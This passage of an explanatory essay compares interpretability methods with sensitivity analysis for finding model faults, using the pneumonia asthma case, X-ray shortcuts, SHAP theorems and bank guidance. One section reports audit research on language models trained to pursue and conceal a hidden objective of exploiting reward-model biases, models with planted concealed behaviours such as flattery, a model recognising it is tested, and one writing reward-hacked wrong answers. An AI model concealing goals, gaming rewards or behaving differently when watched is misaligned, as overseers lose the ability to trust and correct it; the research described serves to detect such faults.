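The interviews suggest several reasons. Explanations often contradicted experts' beliefs about their field, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental pattern in the data. An engineer can investigate such a contradiction, but a company would hesitate to show it to a customer. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some could help an outsider reconstruct private training data.

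This is good evidence about who used explanations in 2019, but it concerns post-hoc explanations of single predictions, mostly at members of one non-profit network, the Partnership on AI. It does not show how people use models they can read directly. Engineers may also have been the main users because the tools were too weak for anyone else.

Even engineers who use interpretability methods may not benefit from them. In a more recent position paper, Orgad and colleagues at Harvard, Google DeepMind and elsewhere concede that many people see interpretability research as having little practical impact, for example on how developers change their models.

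### The pneumonia project

In the 2017 debate, Caruana defended interpretability with the example of a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The example comes from a mid-1990s project in which researchers in Pittsburgh tried to predict which patients could safely be treated at home. Hospital care cost about 18 to 28 times as much as home care.

The first of the project's two sets of records covered 14,199 patients at 78 American hospitals. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the rest. They used each model to pick out the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many died. The models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other, whether they picked 10% of patients or 60%. The researchers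 also noted that it is hard to inspect a trained neural network or to add medical knowledge that the data lack.

The second set covered 2,287 patients, including some whom doctors had treated at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, predicted death within 30 days, a severe complication or an emergency admission to intensive care. These are some of their AUCs on 686 test patients:

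| Model | 800 training cases | 1,601 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, improved training | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| Neural network, standard training | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| Rules | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| Simple Bayes | 0.850 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.774 |

The best network, an average of ten networks with 15,104 weights each, beat logistic regression by 0.09. That large gap was partly the result of a weak interpretable candidate. Logistic regression did much better with half the training data, and the researchers suspected that their method of choosing its inputs was at fault. The rule-based model, which had 35 rules, came within 0.012 of the network. That difference was not statistically significant, as only 79 of the test patients had a dire outcome. Simple Bayes, which like logistic regression adds up one term per input on the log-odds scale, did equally well.

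### The asthma rule

The team's rule-learning program searched the records for rules of the form "if a patient has these features, predict this outcome". In Caruana's account, it produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's chance of dying. This seemed odd even without medical training, and the team raised it with the doctors at the next project meeting.

The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals consider them high-risk and may send them straight to intensive care. This treatment works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients. Without it, they would be in much greater danger.

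A test score cannot reveal the problem. Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die at home, but only 5% die after intensive care, while 11% of other patients die. The records contain only the 5% and the 11%, so a model trained on them learns that patients with asthma are at lower risk. Its predictions are correct for both the training and test patients, because both groups were treated at the same hospitals. If a hospital then uses the model to send patients with asthma home, four times as many of them die.

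The researchers knew that their data had this general weakness. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) described the rule-learning program and tested it on the first set of records. One version classed 1,521 test patients as low-risk. Of these, 15 died, or about 1%, which was the level the doctors wanted. But all of these patients had been in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues pointed out that any model built from such data relies on the assumption that patients who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home.

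The second set of records included patients treated at home, but the difficulty remained. At one setting, the neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and only five of those 394 had a dire outcome. However, 132 of the 394 had received hospital care. The researchers had to assume that these patients would have done as well without it, and the asthma rule is a reason to doubt that.

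According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the team reasoned that if the rule-learning program had found the asthma pattern, the more accurate network must have found it too. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients or removing asthma from its inputs, but they decided against using it on patients because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

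The team went ahead with interpretable models such as logistic regression. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the developers could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

The case is good evidence that reading a model can expose a fault that a test score hides. It is weaker evidence that the deployed model must be interpretable, because the fault was in the data and a readable model trained on the same data was enough to find it. A developer who intends to use an opaque model could also build an interpretable one to look for such faults. The team objected that the rules might not reveal everything the network had learned, and later work showed that the rules had missed some patterns.

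Some details are less certain than retellings suggest. The story comes from two accounts Caruana gave about 20 years later, and neither describes checking the doctors' explanation against treatment records. The AUCs of 0.86 and 0.77 often quoted with the asthma rule come from the second set of records, where the outcome was broader than death. On the first set, where Caruana and colleagues later found the asthma pattern again, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02.

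### Seeing and editing the pattern

In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalized additive model to data from the same 14,199 patients. The model had one term for each of 46 inputs and ten terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for boosted trees. Caruana considers it as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s.

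The asthma term was easy to find because each input has its own graph, and the graph for asthma showed a lower risk for patients who had it. A developer can delete or redraw this term without changing the other graphs. In an invented example, one patient's terms add up to −2.2 on the log-odds scale, which is a risk of about 10%, and asthma contributes −0.4 to this total. Deleting the asthma term raises the total to −1.8 and the risk to 14%. Redrawing it at +0.4 instead raises the risk to 20%.

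The graphs also revealed problems that the project had missed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease, heart disease and a history of chest pain all appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason asthma did. The rule-learning program had not produced rules about chest pain or heart disease. This is the best evidence that the team was right to be cautious, since fixing only the asthma pattern would have left other dangerous patterns in the network.

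Some of the oddities came from record-keeping or from having too few patients. The heart-rate graph had a strange shape, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database had stored normal and missing rates as zero, and 91% of patients had that value. The age graph showed risk falling after 100, where there were very few patients. In later slides, Caruana fixed this by preventing the curve from falling. He also warned that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human, social or policy effects.

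A doctor who redraws the asthma term must still use judgement and other knowledge to choose its height, because the records do not show how patients with asthma would have fared at home. Caruana considers it unsafe to leave asthma out of the data before training, and advises keeping such inputs and editing what the model learns from them. One likely reason is that, without asthma in the data, related inputs such as wheezing would take over part of its effect.

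To judge whether the pattern needs repair, someone reading the graph also has to know what decision the model will support. An insurer that wants to predict how many patients will die should keep the pattern, because patients with asthma do die less often under current treatment.

### A debugging procedure

Neural networks that read chest X-rays have had a similar problem with shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) investigated one in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, using 158,323 images from three American sources. Their work shows how a developer can go from suspecting a shortcut to fixing it.

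1. **Form a suspicion.** A network trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.931 on held-back images from the same two places. On images from Indiana, it fell to 0.815.
2. **Inspect the model.** Heat maps of what influenced the output highlighted areas outside the lungs. One was a corner where technicians place a metal marker to show the patient's left or right side.
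3. **Confirm the suspicion.** About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, but only 1% of the NIH images did. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time, so the shortcut was available. The team then varied the data. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score at those two hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana did not improve with it.
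4. **Repair the data or the model.** The team drew new training samples in which pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, so that recognising the hospital no longer helped.
5. **Test again on data without the shortcut.** The network trained on balanced samples did about as well in Indiana as at the two original hospitals.

The last step needs new data because removing a shortcut can lower the score on the original test set, where the shortcut also works. A developer who judged the repair by that score might undo it. The same applies to the asthma edit.

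DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) describe a more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Researchers had trained many COVID-19 detectors on images of infected patients from one source and images of other patients from another. Detectors the team trained this way had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images, but only about 0.7 to 0.8 on images from elsewhere. Taking both groups of images from the same region of Spain did not solve the problem.

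Heat maps highlighted text markers, the edges of the images and the position of the shoulders. The team also trained a second network to alter an image until the detector changed its answer, which showed what kind of change mattered. They then edited X-rays directly, for example by swapping the markers between images, and confirmed that this changed the detector's output.

In both studies, the clearest sign of a fault was a poor score at another hospital, which a developer can measure without interpretability. The heat maps helped the researchers guess the cause. Without a guess, they would have had to try many changes to the images at random. But a heat map alone could not have confirmed the cause, because it shows which part of an image influenced the model's output, not what the model used there.

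### Tests of the tools

The X-ray researchers confirmed what the heat maps suggested. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed why such confirmation is necessary. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed everything it had learned. A heat map that explains the network should then change completely. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same maps as before, and these resembled the output of a simple program that traces the edges in a picture. Two other methods, plain gradients and Grad-CAM, passed the test.

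Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) disputed how much the check proves. They argued that a network with random upper layers still passes on much of the information from its lower layers, so a reasonable heat map may rightly stay similar. They also showed that meaningless, noisy maps can do well on the check. It is therefore better for raising doubts about a method than for ranking several.

A method can pass this check without helping anyone find a fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues gave people heat maps and asked them to judge whether an image classifier was fit for use. Participants failed to identify the defective models from the maps and relied mainly on whether the predictions were right, a simple baseline that the maps did not improve on.

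Shortcuts are hardest for a developer to find when nobody suspects them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this by planting shortcuts, such as a visible tag or a slight blur of the background, in images that included hand and knee X-rays. The researchers tried heat maps, tests for named concepts, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. None reliably revealed a shortcut to someone who did not already know what to look for, and the blur was especially hard to find. Some heat maps also suggested that a model was using a shortcut when it was not.

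These results limit the debugging argument considerably. An engineer can tolerate false leads, but the tools are most useful once the engineer suspects a particular fault, and forming the right suspicion may be the hardest part. The pneumonia case went better because the program printed its rules in terms that doctors understood, and one rule was plainly odd. Similarly, a model that shows the effect of asthma in its own graph lets people notice the problem without first guessing that asthma matters.

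People may still miss a model's faults when its graphs are readable. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using two tools, the additive model from the InterpretML package and the explanation method SHAP. They observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 more. Several of the researchers had helped to build InterpretML.

The team planted ordinary faults in a dataset about income. For example, they changed the recorded age of some high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. This produced a false jump in the graph at 38. Many participants accepted the displays without question or invented reasons for strange patterns, and few could accurately describe what the displays showed. Some trusted the tools simply because they were publicly available and widely used.

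This is direct evidence about the people interpretability is supposed to help most. It suggests that a developer should plant a known fault in a copy of the model and see whether the reviewers find it. If they miss it, their approval of the real model means little. The doctors in the pneumonia project knew how hospitals treat asthma, an advantage that data scientists may lack.

Later work on images has tried to show what a network has recognised as well as where. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports tests in which users could find biases with heat maps in simple situations, but the maps were of little use in complicated ones. One of the two causes Fel considers is that heat maps reveal too little. His alternative, CRAFT, extracts the visual concepts a network uses and estimates how important each one is. A developer could then see that a detector had responded to a printed letter,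 whereas a heat map would only highlight the corner where it appeared. The developer would still have to judge whether the detector should rely on that concept.

### Looking for hidden objectives in language models

A language model has no graph for each input, so engineers rely on more experimental tools to look inside it. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether such tools could expose a fault that a model conceals. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe the test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

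The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about the scoring program that companies use to train such models. According to these documents, the program had 52 strange biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases that it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the program.

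Four teams who did not know about this aim had three days to investigate the model. Three could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. An engineer can look for features connected with a suspicious topic and see when they become active.

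The result shows that access matters, but it does not show how much of the success came from interpretability. The fourth team lacked both the model's internal workings and the training data, which contained documents describing the scoring program's supposed preferences. Separating the effects of the two would have required a team with the data alone. The teams also had good reason to expect that there was something to find, whereas engineers checking an ordinary model do not know whether there is.

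*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) later made the comparison with simpler methods more directly. It contains 56 language models with planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country, which the models do not admit to when asked. Another language model, acting as an investigator, tries to discover each behaviour with different sets of tools. Tools that examined internal activity sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent many varied prompts and analysed the answers. Some tools found useful evidence when tested alone but did not help the investigator, which failed to use that evidence well.

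This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's exercise because it covers many models and compares the tools under similar conditions. It counts against the view that looking inside a language model is currently the best way to find a fault. But an experienced human investigator might use the internal evidence better, and a real fault may be harder to provoke with prompts than a planted one.

### Google DeepMind's change of approach

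Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view of its own tools. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intentions in users' prompts. Their baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity with weights fitted to labelled examples. The probe did better than detectors built from a sparse autoencoder's features, including on kinds of prompts absent from the training examples.

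Later that year, the team announced that it had largely stopped trying to work out a network's complete mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends choosing a measurable task connected with a real safety problem and trying the simplest methods first. These include prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, fitting a probe, and steering (adding something to the model's internal activity and observing how its behaviour changes). The paper recommends developing a more complex method only after the simple ones have failed.

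The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had earlier hoped for a full account of how language models work. In an interview recorded in July 2025, he discussed a more modest aim, which the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2025) summarises as identifying 90% of the concepts that a model uses 90% of the time, and relying on other techniques to fill the gaps.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports the change with an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, which raised the concern from the previous section that its good behaviour might not carry over to normal use. Anthropic's researchers found internal activity associated with this recognition and suppressed it, and in some tests the model then behaved worse. Nanda points out that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

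Researchers used interpretability here to answer a question that is hard to settle with prompts alone. But suppressing internal activity can also damage a model in other ways, so researchers need to check that suppressing unrelated activity does not have the same effect.

In other cases, the fault is already visible in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, describes it working out the right answer to a mathematics problem and then repeatedly writing a wrong one that training had rewarded by mistake. The researchers found that internal features associated with panic and anxiety were active when this happened. That may matter to people interested in the model's welfare, but it wasn't needed to notice the conflict.

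Some people object to judging interpretability by immediate results. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will prove useful, and asks how Newton or Darwin could have justified their work by its effects within ten years. Contributors to the forum discussion *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* add that comparing interpretability with methods that need fewer resources rewards whatever improves a score, whether or not it produces understanding. They are also sceptical of recent tools that describe a model's internal activity in words, because these tools may report thoughts the model never had, and users cannot trace which part of the activity led to the description.

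These are reasonable arguments for funding some research without an immediate use. They are weaker as advice to a developer who has to check a model before launch and needs to know which method will find the most faults in the time available. For language models, the comparisons so far suggest starting with varied prompts, the model's written reasoning and, if the developer has access to it, a search of the training data. A lender that rents its model from another company, like Anthropic's fourth team, usually can't see the training data or the model's internal activity.

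## Which faults each approach can find

In the AuditBench experiments, an automated investigator was best at finding planted behaviours in language models when it sent varied prompts instead of examining internal activity. This fits the broader claim that systematic sensitivity analysis matters more than interpretability, though how well that claim holds depends on the kind of fault.

### The case for varying the inputs

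A model helps or harms people through its outputs, and sensitivity analysis directly measures how those outputs change when the inputs change. For example, a lender could raise the debt ratio by five points in the records of 2,000 past applicants, rerun the model, and find that 300 of them lose their approval.

The analyst does not need to see inside the model, so a hospital can test one whose formula the vendor keeps secret. Another analyst can check the numerical results by repeating the runs.

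Sensitivity analysis also depends less on anyone's skill at reading a model. Data scientists have looked at readable graphs and accepted faults that researchers planted. Experts read Pennsylvania's simple risk score without noticing that it predicted reoffending for every man under 21. A program that changed the criminal records of young men and reran the score would have shown this immediately.

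### The main objection

Someone who runs a perturbation test learns only about the changes they thought to make. A model with 20 inputs has 1,140 possible groups of three, and the tester also has to choose which values to try in each group. With images, the tester may not even know which features to change. For example, few people testing a COVID-19 detector would have started with the position of the patient's shoulders.

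Global methods such as Sobol indices partly answer this objection because they vary all the listed inputs together, so nobody has to single one out. But they only measure how much each input affects the model's output, so to find a fault, someone still has to know how large that effect should be.

It can be hard to judge whether a model's estimate should change when an input changes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model correct another input. Suppose a skin thermometer reads too high in warm rooms, and the records include room temperature. Room temperature does not predict who is ill, but a good model uses it to subtract the room's effect from the thermometer reading. Its estimate should therefore change if room temperature changes while the reading stays fixed. A tester who expected no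 change would reject a good model, and someone who saw the weight on room temperature in a linear model could make the same mistake.

### The asthma fault under each approach

Switching asthma on and off in the opaque pneumonia model would have shown that it predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. But someone would have had to test that input and know that asthma should not lower the risk of a patient sent home.

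Varying the input is the easier part. The later additive model had 46 inputs, and a program can vary each in turn for all 14,199 patients with about 650,000 predictions, which a fast model makes in seconds. This gives the analyst a list of 46 effects, much like the graphs of a generalized additive model (GAM).

A ranking by importance could still hide the fault. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma, it lowers their log-odds of dying by 0.4, and the log-odds have a total variance of 1. If asthma is independent of the other inputs and does not interact with them, its share of the variance is

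0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4² ≈ 0.014

or 1.4%. An analyst who studied only the inputs with large Sobol indices would skip asthma, although the model is dangerous for one patient in ten.

An average effect can also hide a fault. If an opaque model lowers the estimated risk for half of the patients with asthma and raises it equally for the rest, the average effect of asthma is zero. In a GAM, the asthma graph and any pair terms that include asthma together show every effect of asthma on the estimated risk. This completeness is the main advantage of reading the model.

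Both approaches needed a doctor, because only someone who knew how hospitals treat these patients could say why the pattern was dangerous.

### Seven kinds of fault

| Fault | Varying the inputs | Reading an interpretable model | Post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong effect of a known input | Shows its size and direction, if someone tests that input | Shows the effect of every input, but a reader has to recognise the error | May show it, but the sign of a score can mislead |
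| Shortcut already suspected | Can confirm it, if the tester can add or remove the feature | Shows whether the model uses it, if it is a named input | Can support the suspicion, which then needs a test |
| Shortcut not suspected | Usually misses it, unless the feature is among the inputs tested | Can expose it if it is a named input | Unreliable in experiments |
| Interaction of several inputs | Measures its strength, and its form with further tests | Shows pairs in a GAM or combinations in a small tree | Usually hides it in one score per input |
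| Rare trigger | Usually misses it | Can show it in a very small model | Usually misses it |
| Distribution shift | Shows the response to changes that someone simulates | Shows how the model treats unusual values | May stop matching the model |
| Wrong target | Cannot establish it | Cannot establish it, but may offer a clue | Cannot establish it |

The two rows on shortcuts explain much of the disagreement. Swapping the text markers between images gave the X-ray researchers better evidence than any heat map, but they had no reason to try it until they suspected the markers. An interpretable model helps someone form such a suspicion only if the shortcut has its own column, such as a hospital code, and a table of pixels has no such column.

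A large gap between an input's total and first-order Sobol indices suggests that the input interacts with others, but it does not show which ones or how. A heat map of a GAM's pair term shows which two inputs act together and how. But a GAM without that term cannot represent the interaction, and may predict badly for patients in whom it matters.

Every method can miss a rare trigger, an unusual input or combination of inputs that changes the output, unless the model is small enough for someone to check all of it.

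Distribution shift is the best argument for looking beyond behaviour. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) studied policies, which are rules for choosing a series of actions. It verified that several policies behaved identically under the original conditions, although explanations showed that they relied on different inputs. When the conditions changed, the policies behaved differently. More testing under the original conditions could not have revealed this. The different inputs were a warning sign, but the researchers still had to run the policies under new conditions to see how their behaviour would differ.

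An explanation can also fail when conditions change. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, considers a simplified account that predicts almost as well as the original model on average but is wrong about some group of cases. If cases from that group replace a share λ of the data, then

extra error of the simplified account ≥ λδ − ε₀

Here δ is its average extra error within the group, and ε₀ is the largest difference in overall error at the start. With λ = 10%, δ = 0.5 and ε₀ = 0.01, the extra error is at least 0.04. A hospital that approved an explanation on last year's patients should therefore check it again when its patients change.

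A wrong target is a fault in what the developer asked the model to predict. Suppose police rearrest 40 of 100 released prisoners. Perhaps 40 reoffended and police caught them all, or perhaps 60 reoffended and 20 escaped arrest. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) expresses the problem as

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

where o is everything in the records, z is the hidden fact, such as whether someone reoffended, and q is an assumption about how the two are related. Without restrictions on q, every choice of it fits the same records, so even perfect knowledge of p(o) cannot show which is right. The developer needs outside information, such as a survey of crimes that never led to an arrest. The asthma fault is partly of this kind, since the records contained deaths under hospital treatment while the decision depended on the risk at home.

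### Where the two sides overlap

Many post-hoc explanations also work by varying the inputs. To explain a refused loan, LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on them and fits a small linear model to the results. SHAP replaces some inputs with values from other applicants and calculates the average change in the output from restoring each original value. A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the inputs that would turn the refusal into an approval.

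Scholbeck and colleagues call a sensitivity analysis local if it examines a single point. By this definition, LIME and the slopes behind many heat maps are local sensitivity analyses, so rejecting all post-hoc explanation while praising all sensitivity analysis is inconsistent. A more useful distinction is whether the analyst asks a precise question, such as "would paying off this debt change the decision?", or takes a score and works out afterwards what it might mean.

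Explanation methods also have their own settings, such as how far LIME's copies may differ from the applicant. Some methods sample at random. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that SHAP explanations can differ substantially between runs, even for the same person and model. Exact versions of SHAP avoid this for tree-based models. A lender that uses a sampling version should repeat the calculation before giving anyone a reason.

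Varying the inputs is also a good way to check an explanation. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) tests SHAP and LIME explanations this way on house-price and wine-quality data. If an explanation ranks one input highest and another lowest, changing the highest-ranked input should move the prediction more than changing the lowest-ranked one. It did in 94% of cases on the housing data, but only in 74% to 80% on the wine data, where the inputs are more correlated.

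The researchers also changed the inputs with explanation scores close to zero. Between 26% and 33% of these still shifted the prediction or the explanation by more than the researchers' tolerance. A hospital that wants to drop an input should therefore rely on that input's total Sobol index, not on a low explanation score.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular explanations may be no better than guessing at showing how a model responds to a change. Their result covers methods that give each input a score and have two properties:

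- completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output for a set of comparison cases, called the baseline; and
- linearity: if the model only adds up separate effects, each input's score depends on its own effect alone.

SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method common for neural networks.

The theorem has two main conditions. The model must belong to a class, such as neural networks, that is flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way farther from it. The baseline must also include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about.

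Suppose the user wants to know whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Whatever rule the user applies to the scores, in the worst case

chance of recognising a rise + chance of recognising a fall ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1.

An invented example with a single input shows why. A patient's temperature, rescaled, is x = 0.5, and temperatures in the baseline are spread evenly from −1 to 1. One model gives the risk score x², so very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous. Another gives −x/6, so risk falls as temperature rises. With only one input, the SHAP score is the model's output minus its average output:

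first model: 0.25 − 1/3 = −1/12

second model: −1/12 − 0 = −1/12

The two models' explanations are identical. But if the patient's temperature rises to 0.6, the first model's output rises from 0.25 to 0.36, while the second's falls slightly. Rerunning each model at 0.6 reveals the difference, and so does looking at the two curves. The theorem is therefore not an objection to reading a whole curve in a GAM.

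The result is about guarantees, so SHAP may still be right in some cases, and a user who knows that a model is simple may be able to trust SHAP's scores. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether a user could tell from the scores which direction to move an input and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simple slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

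The researchers had found the right answers by running each network on altered copies of the case. They recommend this direct approach, and calculated how many runs it would take to detect whether a 5% change in ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such an influence over 90% of the time without false alarms. A single input would need about five runs by their formula.

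This is strong support for sensitivity analysis, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs that have to change together. The calculation also assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, which decision trees and boosted trees don't have because their outputs jump.

### Contradictory explanations from equally accurate models

Two models can predict equally well yet have correct explanations that contradict each other. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) call two explanations contradictory if the same input counts in a person's favour in one and against them in the other.

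They worked out when this can happen with linear models. If the inputs are independent, an input's weight can differ from its best value by up to

√(ε / (m + α))

where ε is the extra error that the developer accepts, m is the average squared value of the input, and α is a penalty that training places on large weights. With ε = 0.01, m = 1 and α close to 0, the margin is 0.1. If the best weight is 0.05, a nearly equal model could have a weight of −0.05. Correlation makes this worse. If the input has a correlation of 0.9 with another, the margin grows to about 0.23.

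Explanations can differ between models even when their predictions agree. Brunet and colleagues trained 200 small neural networks that differed only in their random starting points and kept the best 3%, with accuracies between 93.3% and 93.6%. For some inputs, these networks gave nearly the same prediction but responded very differently to changes in the inputs. *Signal or noise?* reports something similar for networks that read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. All the networks performed well, but the correlation between their explanation maps averaged 0.52.

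*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often models that make the same prediction explain it differently, using 24 tabular datasets. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression, then compared their SHAP explanations for people about whom all five agreed. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rankings of inputs had a correlation below 0.5. For defendants whom XGBoost and logistic regression both rated high-risk, XGBoost's explanation ranked previous convictions first, while logistic regression's ranked age first.

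XGBoost was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, averaging 82.7% against 79.2%. The models also differed in form, since XGBoost is tree-based and logistic regression is linear. Agreement was much higher between two tree-based models (average correlation 0.68) than between a tree-based and a linear one (0.42).

That difference may explain why Spieker and colleagues found less disagreement. They trained 85 models of six types, but only tree-based ones were accurate enough to compare. The top inputs according to SHAP differed between two models in just 10% to 12% of cases. In most of those, the disagreement did not match a real difference in how the models responded to changes, so it seems to have come from the explanation method. The models in Li's example also mostly agreed. Five models trained on an invented credit score with independent inputs all ranked the two most important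 inputs correctly, but two of the models reversed the order of the other two inputs.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that some disagreement is unavoidable when inputs are strongly correlated. If one good model relies more on income and another relies more on debt ratio, no single ranking of the inputs can match both models, stay the same after retraining and still put one input above the other. The argument is short and convincing. The paper also reports unstable rankings on 68% of 77 public datasets, but this needs independent confirmation. It misdescribes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

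One remedy is to average the importance scores of many models. Caraker and colleagues recommend using at least 25, and accept that equally useful inputs will tie. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) also found averaging promising but did not consider the problem solved. But the average describes the group of models. An applicant refused by one model still needs to know what that model did, unless the lender bases its decisions on the average of all the models.

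How much these contradictions matter depends on what the explanation is for. A developer looking for faults needs to understand the model that will be used, so it does not matter if another model would have worked differently. The contradictions matter a great deal to someone who wants to learn about the world or justify a refusal. Madsen and colleagues point out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, the group of models that predict about equally well.

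Interpretable models also have this problem, as the formula for linear models shows. Sensitivity analysis has it too, because the analyst varies the inputs of one particular model. The remedy for both approaches is to compare several good models, as with GAMs that have correlated inputs.

### Which approach to use first

Sensitivity analysis is better for confirming a suspected fault and measuring its size. Reading a model is better for noticing a fault that nobody suspected, provided that the inputs have meanings a person knows. Since suspicion has to come before confirmation, a developer with access to the data can combine them in this order:

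1. Check what the recorded outcome means and whether it matches the decision, because none of the later steps can establish this.
2. Build an interpretable model and ask experts to read it, even if an opaque model will go into use.
3. Vary every input of the model that will go into use, and compare the size and direction of each effect with what the experts wrote down beforehand.
4. Design perturbation tests for each suspicion, including known shortcuts and combinations of inputs.
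5. Test the model on cases from another place or a later date.
6. Use post-hoc explanations to investigate predictions that still look odd, and confirm what they suggest by changing the input.

Experts reading the interpretable model in step 2 may miss faults that only the opaque model has learned. Step 3 can catch some of these faults, and step 5 can show that something is wrong even when nobody has guessed what it is.

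Varying the inputs is enough when the question and the right answer are both clear in advance. A hospital that wants to know whether its model handles blood sugar in new units only has to convert the values and compare the decisions. Varying the inputs is also the main option for a buyer who can run a vendor's model but cannot inspect it, though that buyer is less likely to find an unexpected fault.

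A person can find out how a very small model behaves just by reading it. The sleep apnoea scorecard described earlier distinguishes two age groups, two sexes, three ranges of body mass index, and patients with or without hypertension. That makes 24 kinds of patient, so a doctor can work out the result for all of them on one sheet of paper.

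## What regulators and courts require

A lender or hospital also has to check whether the law rules out a model it is considering. None of the American and European rules described here requires an interpretable model, but they can make an opaque one more expensive to use. Bank and medical regulators mainly want evidence that a model works, while credit and data protection laws give refused applicants a right to know why they were refused.

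### Bank supervision in the United States

From 2011 until April 2026, American bank supervisors relied on guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) developed it, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) reproduces the text with small changes.

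Under this guidance, banks were to use sensitivity analysis, where appropriate, when developing and validating a model. They were to make small changes to the inputs and check that the output stayed within an expected range, vary several inputs together to find unexpected interactions, and try extreme values. They were to repeat these checks periodically after the model went into use. Managers needed a plan for acting on poor results, such as limiting the model's use or replacing it.

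The guidance did not prohibit opaque models, but it called on banks to document a model's design, theory and logic, and warned that risk increases with complexity. It also required "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. A reviewer can dispute a single curve in an additive model, but has to rely much more on test results when the model is opaque.

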